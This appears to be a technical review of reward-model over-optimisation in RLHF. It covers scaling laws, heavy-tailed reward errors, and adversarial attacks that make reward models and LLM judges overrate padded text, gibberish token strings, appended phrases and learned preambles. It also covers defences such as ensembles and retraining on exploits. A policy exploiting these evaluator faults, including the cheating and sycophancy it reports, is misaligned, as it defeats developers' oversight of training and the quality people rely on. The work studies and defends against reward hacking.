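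Some fitting errors have a systematic cause. Suppose that raters prefer detailed answers, and that longer answers are usually more detailed. A reward model can then predict the raters' choices well from length alone. Once the policy starts to pad its answers, length no longer indicates detail, and the score rises although raters like the answers no better. Length is then much like a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, useful on ordinary inputs and misleading on optimised ones. To correct the error, the developer needs comparisons in which the longer answer is less detailed, since more comparisons between ordinary answers would do little to help.

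Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured which features a real reward model rewards. They used a public preference dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 pairs, and an open reward model before and after it was trained on those pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, label every text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same.

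Before training on the dataset, the reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, as the dataset's makers intended. Training also cut the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81. Because the model already had this bonus before training on the dataset, the bonus cannot have come only from the raters who labeled these pairs. A regression on scores doesn't show whether the remaining 0.81 matches those raters' own taste for eloquence. Finding out would require the same regression on the raters' choices and another on true quality, so that one set of weights could be subtracted from the other as in the example.

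Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model contradicted the human label on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. Poor fitting explains only part of this. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noisy or ambiguous labels, which is consistent with InstructGPT's labelers disagreeing with one another 27% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo doesn't measure true quality either. When both models contradict the human label, the rater may have made a mistake, or language models may share a preference that people do not have.

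In a further test, the researchers rewrote texts from the dataset in a more positive tone, and the reward model's scores often moved further from the human preferences. Those preferences were for the original texts, so the result does not show whether the new tone would also have swayed the raters. Showing people the rewritten pairs would help to settle this. If a positive tone raises their approval as much as it raises the score, with the content unchanged, the reward model learned the error from the raters. If only the score rises, the error came from fitting the model.

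## What happens as the substitute is optimised harder

An attacker can optimise harder by altering a picture more, and a developer can do so by training the policy longer against the same reward model. In the 2016 image attacks, larger alterations fooled the target more often until the rate levelled off. In simulations of RLHF, the target's ratings of the policy's outputs rise at first and then fall. These results are compatible because the attack experiments count the target's errors, while the simulations measure its ratings.

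### How much a picture may change

Papernot and colleagues tested a substitute of the same design as the target. When the fast gradient sign method shifted each pixel by $\varepsilon=0.25$, the transfer rate, meaning the share of altered digits that fooled the target, was 22.35%. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ it was 85.22%, so at least 62% of the digits fooled the target at the larger shift but not at the smaller one.

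Part of the reason is that a longer step makes up for a poorly aligned gradient. A large alteration can also remove the evidence for the right label. Black and white pixels differ by 1, and the attacker can reduce that difference to $1-2\varepsilon$. That leaves half the contrast at $\varepsilon=0.25$, a fifth at 0.4 and none at 0.5. At 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier could label them all correctly.

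This destruction helps an untargeted attack. As $\varepsilon$ grew, MetaMind's network labeled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, whatever the original digit was. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, it already classified 89% of the 3s as 8s.

A second method, which changes only the most influential pixels but changes them a lot, has a similar effect to changing every pixel a little. Its average transfer rate rose from 14.70% to 55.53% when the share of altered pixels rose from 7.14% (56 of 784) to 28.57% (224). Larger alterations also got past some defenses. A classifier trained on adversarial examples of size 0.15 misclassified 38.54% of pictures altered by 0.3 and 71.25% of those altered by 0.4. The classifier trained on examples of size 0.3 misclassified only 10.30% of pictures altered by 0.4.

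People notice larger alterations more easily. Papernot and colleagues considered alterations of 0.3 hard to see on traffic signs, and advised against going above 0.4 on digits because transfer improved little beyond that. Once a picture has changed so much that people are unsure what it shows, it is also unclear whether the classifier has misread it.

### What a KL limit restricts

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to every pixel of every picture, but KL divergence is an average over the policy's answers. It therefore restricts how often the policy gives unusual answers more than how unusual each one is. Suppose the policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and the starting model would give it once in ten billion tries. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.17.

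Best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Always taking the better of two answers therefore costs 0.19, slightly more than the one-in-ten-billion answer. Taking the best of 1,000 costs 5.9.

### A reward model in the raters' place

Measuring how approval changes with KL takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, as the target. They used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marked the higher-scoring answer as the winner. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and trained substitutes with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

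They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each substitute, using best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually without a KL penalty. At each stage they scored the policy's answers with both the substitute and the gold model. They normalised the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the gold scores had a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

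Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence,

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

because KL behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ (α and β in the paper) differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails near the start of training.

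### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$, the derivative is $a-2bd$, so

$$d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

The gold score is back to zero at $d=a/b$, twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a-b\log d-b$, so

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R^*=b\,e^{a/b-1},$$

and the gain has vanished at $d=e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak and 7.4 times its divergence.

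The paper plots its fitted coefficients without listing them, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.15$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives:

| Candidates $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |

Choosing from 60,000 candidates is then about as good as choosing from four, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning with $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, the gold score peaks at 0.74 when the divergence is 55, and the gain has disappeared by a divergence of about 400.

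Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same result, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score, so these divergences don't show that it optimised harder. In the discussion under the post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the main reason given for using KL was that earlier work had used it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the substitute's score rather than against KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the scores, but its gold score peaked higher.

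Independent normal noise in the reward model can't explain the decline, because it only shrinks the gain from each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues attribute part of $a$ to such noise. They attribute $b$ mostly to answers that are unlike those in the comparisons and for which cues such as length no longer predict approval.

### Bigger substitutes, more labels and the KL penalty

Larger substitutes gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the parameter count grew. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, a small decrease in $b$ moves the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the peak from 0.74 to 0.93 and moves it from a divergence of 55 to 106.

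More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, substitutes of every size did hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't raise the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 did. The researchers also suspected that two substitutes with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and number of labels, but found only weak evidence for this.

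A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than a smaller one because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the substitute's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both.

A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from going far past the peak in gold score, but at any given divergence it raised the substitute's score without changing the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

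Their formula also gives a rough value for fresh labels. Suppose that the developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. Each round contributes $(d/k)\,(a-b\log(d/k))$, and the total exceeds the single-round score by

$$b\,d\,\log k .$$

The second round adds more than the third, and the third more than the fourth. This fits the diminishing gains that Wolf and colleagues found, although the distances in their most reliable design did not add up as the formula assumes.

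### Errors and approval

The attack curve rises with $\varepsilon$ because it includes every error the target makes, even when the input has merely confused it. The gold curve falls after its peak because confusing the gold reward model does not produce a high score.

The curves run the same way when similar quantities are plotted. In RLHF, the substitute increasingly overrates the policy's answers, compared with the gold model, as optimisation continues. In an image attack, the closest equivalent to approval is the share of pictures that receive a label chosen in advance. That share need not keep rising with $\varepsilon$, since MetaMind's network tended to classify images as 4s and 8s whatever the original digit was.

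A falling gold score is a sign of poor transfer. The policy has moved towards answers that exploit the substitute but not the target, so only the substitute's score rises. If every exploit also worked on the target, approval would keep rising with the reward-model score, and a developer watching for a peak in approval would not find one. A late peak can therefore mean either that the reward model is good at recognising quality or that it has accurately learned the raters' mistakes.

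### Rare answers with extreme scores

The fitted curves describe averages over answers whose scores lie in a fairly narrow range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what a KL penalty can guarantee if the reward model's error is occasionally enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the reward-model score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error, and consider how $X$ varies over the starting model's answers.

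A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0 .$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true value is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the starting model.

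The proof constructs a policy that writes extreme answers slightly more often than the starting model does. Suppose the starting model writes an answer with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the new policy does so with probability $10/t$. The average score then rises by at least about 10 points, whatever $t$ is. With $t=1{,}000$, the policy exploits the error in 1% of its answers, at a divergence of about 0.08. With $t=100{,}000$, it does so in 0.01% of its answers, at a divergence of about 0.0013. If the error had a light tail, with a starting probability of $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases.

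Light tails do give a KL limit some force. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show this for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t>0$, a policy at distance $d$ can raise the average reward by at most $d^2/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The tightest bound comes from $t=\sqrt2\,d/\sigma$, which gives

$$\text{gain}\le\sqrt2\,\sigma d .$$

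The same inequality applies to the reward model's error if that error is normally distributed. In that case, no policy with a KL divergence of 8 can gain more than four standard deviations from the error.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best result scored about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average, so producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The chatbot was so unlikely to write this text that even the 1% rate would require a divergence of 13.35, the same as best-of-$n$ sampling with 1.7 million candidates.

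For these reward models, the catastrophic case looks unlikely, though light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also point out that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents the problem. A developer could therefore cap the score of each answer, which limits the reward from a rare exploit in a way that a KL penalty alone doesn't.

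Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without bound. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, gold scores fell instead, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. It was probably independence, because a reward model that scores padding too highly makes its largest errors on answers that padding has made worse.

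### Measurements since 2024

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and it measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers instead of by a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The results are therefore better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact formula. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

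Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose one, based on a model in which each answer has a normally distributed gold reward and the developer learns about answers only from $M$ comparisons. The gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{d^2,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation has no more information to work with. The logarithm makes extra labels expensive. With $p=1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling set by the data by only 8%.

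Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score under best-of-$n$ grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward models. For those models, growth in line with $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, at 99.0%, while linear growth in $M$ explained only 57.1%. The rule still fitted when they reversed a third of the labels at random. But they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, and they leave training a policy and using human preferences to future work.

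In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did train policies. Their reward models are language models that compare two stories and write a verdict, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on votes on Reddit stories, and smaller judges on the gold model's verdicts. They then trained each policy on a judge's choices between pairs of new stories that the policy had written.

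Over-optimisation appeared here too. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with a version of the judge that had not been trained on the gold labels was at 542 at that step. Over eight matched comparisons, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training. Those trained with judges that gave only a verdict lost an average of 60, although the reasoning judges had agreed with the gold model more often on ordinary stories.

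With reasoning judges, larger policies also peaked earlier, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affects the peak, but they measured KL divergence rather than steps. Both findings could hold if a larger policy covers the same KL distance in fewer steps.

With a verdict-only judge, lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. In these runs of about 260 steps, the stronger penalty mainly held back improvement.

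### What a gold reward model cannot show about people

Gao and colleagues say the main thing their simulation leaves out is the gap between what raters choose and what people really want. One example from their best-of-$n$ runs shows how a gold model can mislead. The prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado. The substitute rated it highly, but the gold model scored it −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the final rise in gold score looks like an error the two models share.

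The stories in Raychev and colleagues' experiment raise a similar doubt. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. The gold model judges two stories at a time, so it can't penalise repetition across hundreds of them, but a regular reader would soon notice. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, one from each kind of training, and preferred the story from training with verdict-only judges in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking. The gold model also gives only verdicts, so its ranking may partly reflect preferences it shares with those judges.

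Gao and colleagues mention that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If they share more faults with each other than with people, a gold model will give high scores to exploits that people would reject, and human approval will peak earlier than the simulated curves do. But people also have weaknesses that a gold model may lack, such as tiredness and limited time to check a claim, so their approval could keep rising on answers that a gold model scores lower. Only experiments with human raters can show which effect is larger.

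## Whether exploits of one reward model work on another

Testing whether an exploit transfers between two reward models is far easier than testing whether it transfers to people. Researchers find answers that one model overrates and have another model score them. An exploit that works on both may come from the raters' labels, a language model that both descend from, or a shared training method. If it works on only one, it is more likely to be a fitting error, which people would not share.

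### A search for answers that two models score differently

Bukharin and colleagues built Adv-RM, a method that finds exploits by reinforcement learning. An attacking policy writes answers, and two reward models score them. $R_1$ is the model under attack, and a low score from $R_2$ serves as a sign that the answer is bad. Both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the attacking policy earns

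$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting model's answers to that prompt, and the constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. The policy must therefore score above that average on $R_1$, and can then gain by widening the gap. The researchers tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12. At 10, lowering $R_2$ by a tenth of a standard deviation increases the reward as much as raising $R_1$ by a full standard deviation.

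The researchers first ran the attack in a simulation, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model replacing the human raters. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels, changing only the random seed that set the order of the training data. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 prompts, and the researchers kept the one on which the two smaller models disagreed most. On test prompts, all of these answers scored above average on the smaller model under attack and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. Even when two reward models are trained on the same labels, an optimiser can exploit faults in one that it can't exploit in the other.

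The next targets were three of the top reward models on the RewardBench test set. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, meaning that the reward model preferred the adversarial answer but the judge preferred an ordinary one.

| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
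| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |

Bukharin and colleagues report a success rate of over 80%, but the rate based on human judgment is slightly below that for the largest model. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each pair, judged only about 50 pairs per method, so the two lower human-judged rates have standard errors of 5 to 6 points.

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger Nemotron model to text without punctuation. When the researchers scored each attack's answers with the other reward models, they found some weak transfer for the attacks on the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

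These results don't show how often exploits transfer in general, because the objective selects against transfer. At $\lambda=10$, the objective is $1-10=-9$ for an answer that both models score one standard deviation above average, and $1+10=11$ for an answer that $R_1$ scores one above and $R_2$ one below. In the attacks on the Skywork model and the larger Nemotron model, $R_2$ was the smaller Nemotron model, so those attacks were bound to transfer badly to it. Selecting against one model can also reduce transfer to a third. Suppose 30 of a reward model's 100 exploits work on every other reward model and 70 work on it alone. The search discards the 30 that transfer, so a test of the remaining exploits on any other model finds no transfer.

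One of the researchers' checks suggests that answers both models score highly are easy to find. They had set $\lambda$ above 1 because a search for disagreement alone can settle on such answers when the two scores differ. With equal weights, the success rate under the strict standard fell from 92.91% to 16.41% in the simulation. It's unclear how many of the remaining answers were shared exploits and how many were good.

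Ordinary over-optimisation does not select against exploits that transfer. The researchers trained a policy against a single reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In the simulation, only 7.59% of the policy's test answers scored higher than the ordinary answer on that reward model but lower on the gold model. This isn't a transfer rate either, because many of the policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

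### Strings that are not language

The exploits that Adv-RM finds are still mostly readable. In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits that need not be readable. Language models process text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and different model families number them differently. In RLHF, software normally turns the policy's tokens into text, then splits that text into the reward model's tokens. Zhang and colleagues skipped this step and gave the policy's token numbers to the reward model, where they stood for unrelated scraps of words, foreign scripts and code. In a second version, they changed the numbers using a fixed random shuffle. Reinforcement learning then taught the policy which sequences scored highest.

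They attacked two reward models from the same series that were built on different language models. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight strings with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.

| | Llama-based reward model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based reward model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random strings | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
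| Attack with original token numbers | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with shuffled token numbers | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2 and the Qwen-based one sixth, so agreeing with the labels on ordinary answers did not protect them from these attacks. Both models score random strings far below real answers, so they don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Before training, only about 1% of the strings in the shuffled attack on the Llama-based model scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

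Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy against each reward model and scored its strings only on that model, which shows that the same search works on both models but not that any one string does. The winning strings also looked different for each model, and another result suggests that they would transfer poorly. In one attack on the Llama-based model, the full 2,048-token strings scored above 30 on average. When the researchers cut them to 1,792 tokens, the average fell to about 7, and it stayed below GPT-5's at that length and at every shorter length tested. A different reward model would probably not have the same jump at the same length.

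Any reader would recognise these strings as gibberish, so they are clear examples of substitute-only exploits. Ordinary RLHF is less likely to find them, because the policy starts from a model that almost never writes such text.

### Testing attacks on unseen judges

Developers often have a language model grade answers by following written instructions, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Unlike a reward model, the judge is a general-purpose model, but it does the same job. Researchers have tested the transfer of exploits more directly between judges than between reward models.

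Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, took their approach from the image attacks of 2016. They looked for a phrase of up to four words that would raise the grade of any text it followed. At each step they tried every word in an English word list and kept the one that raised the average grade most. The substitute was FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters, and they used only 40 summaries to find the phrase to add to summaries. They then tested the phrase on other judges, which they had not queried during the search.

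The table shows the results for a four-word phrase meant to raise a summary's overall grade, which runs from 1 to 5. The rank compares the altered summary with 15 unaltered ones, so a phrase with no effect would give an average rank of 8.5.

| Judge | Grade without the phrase | Grade with the phrase | Average rank with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (the substitute) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 1.03 |
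| Llama2-7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 9.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 10.46 |

The phrase worked well on one unseen judge and backfired on two. Phrases for raising the grades of chatbot replies transferred better, especially when the judges graded how well a reply continued the conversation. On those replies, shorter phrases worked better than longer ones against GPT-3.5. Raina and colleagues suggest that the longer phrases had begun to fit peculiarities of the substitute, which would be a small-scale form of over-optimisation.

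The attack hardly worked when the judge compared two texts instead of grading one. Even on FlanT5-xl itself, the four-word phrase for overall quality raised a summary's chance of winning from 50% to only 51.3%, and the one for factual consistency raised it to 57.1%. Raina and colleagues first thought this was because the phrase had to work whether the altered text came first or second. But the attack improved little if at all when they always put the altered text in the same position, so the reason remains unclear. This matters for RLHF because a reward model learns from comparisons but scores one answer at a time, as the more vulnerable judges did.

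A subtler attack transferred to every judge. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimised the preamble, the instructions a language model receives before each question, instead of editing the answers. One model wrote preambles, a second model with fixed weights answered the questions, and a judge, Command R+, graded the answers from 1 to 10. The first model was trained on these grades. The preambles were not shown to the judge, and the final test used questions from a different source.

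The next table shows the average grades four judges gave one answering model, Command R7B. For comparison, Alazraki and colleagues also tested a phrase that Raina and colleagues had learned on FlanT5-xl for chatbot replies.

| Judge | Ordinary answers | With learned preambles | With the phrase from Raina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 7.33 |
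| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.06 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 8.94 |

The preambles raised the grades given by the judge used in training by 0.64 points and those given by the other three judges by 0.31 to 0.49. These gains are small on a ten-point scale but several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. On a second benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, the gain was 3.5 points with Command R+ and 1.2 with GPT-4, which was not used in training.

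The comparison with the added phrase is not quite fair, because Raina and colleagues learned the phrase on a much smaller model and for a different task. Still, the difference fits the explanation that exploits transfer through shared features. An odd phrase at the end of an answer exploits how a particular model reacts to particular words, whereas a preamble changes how the whole answer is written, and every judge takes that into account.

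### Errors that models have in common

The preambles didn't improve the answers. On maths and reasoning questions, 45.9% of answers were correct without them and 44.2% with them. Expert annotators who didn't know which answers came from the attack rated answers 6.22 on average without preambles and 6.24 with them. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judges were rewarding layout, since the reasoning in the attacked answers was split into separate paragraphs under clear headings.

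If so, four judges from three companies all made an error that the annotators did not. An exploit can therefore transfer between models without working on people, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Cruder attacks also affect different judges' grades in similar ways. Alazraki and colleagues padded answers, added invented citations, and added claims that most people liked the answer. Each change lowered the grades from all three judges that were not used in training. The lower grades were presumably correct, so correlation between judges can come from accurate grading as well as shared mistakes.

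The Adv-RM results are weak evidence that models from the same family share more errors. Llama 405B's judgments matched people's for the attacks on the Skywork model and the larger Nemotron model. For the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model, which belongs to the Llama family like the judge, Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, compared with 83% for people. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may fool language models used as judges. The gap could also have arisen because gibberish buried in a long text may be hard for the judge to assess, or because of how successes were counted. An attack counted as a success only if the judge preferred the ordinary answer in both orders, so verdicts that changed with the order would have lowered the figure even if the judge was not consistently fooled.

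*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attack techniques and found that several, including one that adds fake reasoning, had high success rates across multiple tasks and models. None of the model families among the ten judges tested was robust to every attack. As with the strings that are not language, though, the success of a method on many models doesn't show that any single input works on many of them.

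### Ensembles of reward models

If each reward model has faults of its own, a developer can train several and optimise the policy against their combined score. The simplest combination is the average. A more cautious one subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{ens}}(x,y)=\bar R(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{std}\big(R_1(x,y),\dots,R_K(x,y)\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the $K$ scores and the weight $\lambda$ is separate from the one in Adv-RM. The most cautious combination takes the lowest score. Suppose an exploit adds 10 points to the score of every reward model it works on, and the developer has five of them.

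| Models that the exploit works on | Gain in the average | Gain in the average minus half the standard deviation | Gain in the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three combinations reduce the reward for an exploit that works on one model, but not for an exploit that works on all five.

The usual references for this approach are *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023). Eisenstein and colleagues state in their subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Bukharin and colleagues, who also cite later ensemble methods, conclude that ensembles can slow reward hacking but not prevent it.

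Correlated errors explain why adding more models helps less and less. If each reward model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big).$$

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the typical error to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77%, and adding more models can't bring it below 71%. The reduction in RLHF is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because training pushes the policy toward answers on which the models' shared error is large.

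Penalizing answers on which reward models disagree also has a drawback. In a simulation, Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement on an answer and that answer's gold score. It was −0.70 for adversarial answers, so strong disagreement was a good indicator of a bad answer. For ordinary answers it was only −0.05, so a penalty there mostly adds noise. They suggest using disagreement to find adversarial examples rather than as a direct penalty during policy training.

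Liu and colleagues also optimised against several models, so that their targeted image attacks would transfer to other models. Exploits that survive the developer's ensemble of reward models have therefore passed the same test that attackers use to find attacks that transfer.

Whether the surviving exploits also work on raters depends on why the models share them. If all the models learned a mistake from the same raters, exploiting it will work on those raters too. But models may also share a fault because they were built from the same language model. The preference for neat layout in the experiment by Alazraki and colleagues seems to be a fault that models share and people don't. Building an ensemble from different language models should remove more of the faults inherited from any one of them.

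### Retraining on the exploits

A developer can also add exploits to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary answer that the reward model had scored above average, and marked the ordinary one as the winner, which required no human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

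The retrained reward models were also more robust in RLHF. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the score declined later and less. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.29% to 83.99%, another case where a test on fixed pairs doesn't reflect a large difference in robustness. Computing time tripled, from 224 to 672 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips.

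A much simpler method did almost as well as the adversarial pairs with real preference data. It trains the reward model on extra pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt, so the model has to learn that relevance matters. Policy training was more stable with the adversarial pairs, but adding more than about 1,000 of them made the final policy worse, perhaps because the exploits were similar and the reward model began to overfit to them.

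A model trained to resist one attack may still fail against others. In the image experiments by Papernot and colleagues, a classifier trained on small alterations still failed on larger ones. Zhang and colleagues propose adding their meaningless strings to the training data, but they leave testing this to future work.

*HARVE* (2026) avoids retraining altogether. A typical reward model ends by multiplying its internal representation $h$ of an answer by a vector of weights $w$, so that the score is $w\cdot h$. The method identifies directions in that representation that go with known exploits, such as length or stylistic polish without substance, and removes them from the weights. If $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted part, the new weights are

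$$w'=w-\sum_{i=1}^{m}(w\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

Across eight reward models, accuracy on test pairs in the targeted categories (the share where the better answer scored higher) rose by 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points better than the stronger retraining method. The formula also removes any useful information along those directions, so a developer would need to check that the model still rewards detail or clarity when it is deserved.

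Defences against one fault can give some protection against others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating in coding tasks, then tested each on the other two faults. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random exploit above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training fault or the test fault was cheating in code. Exploitation also spread between tasks. Training a policy only to cheat in code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

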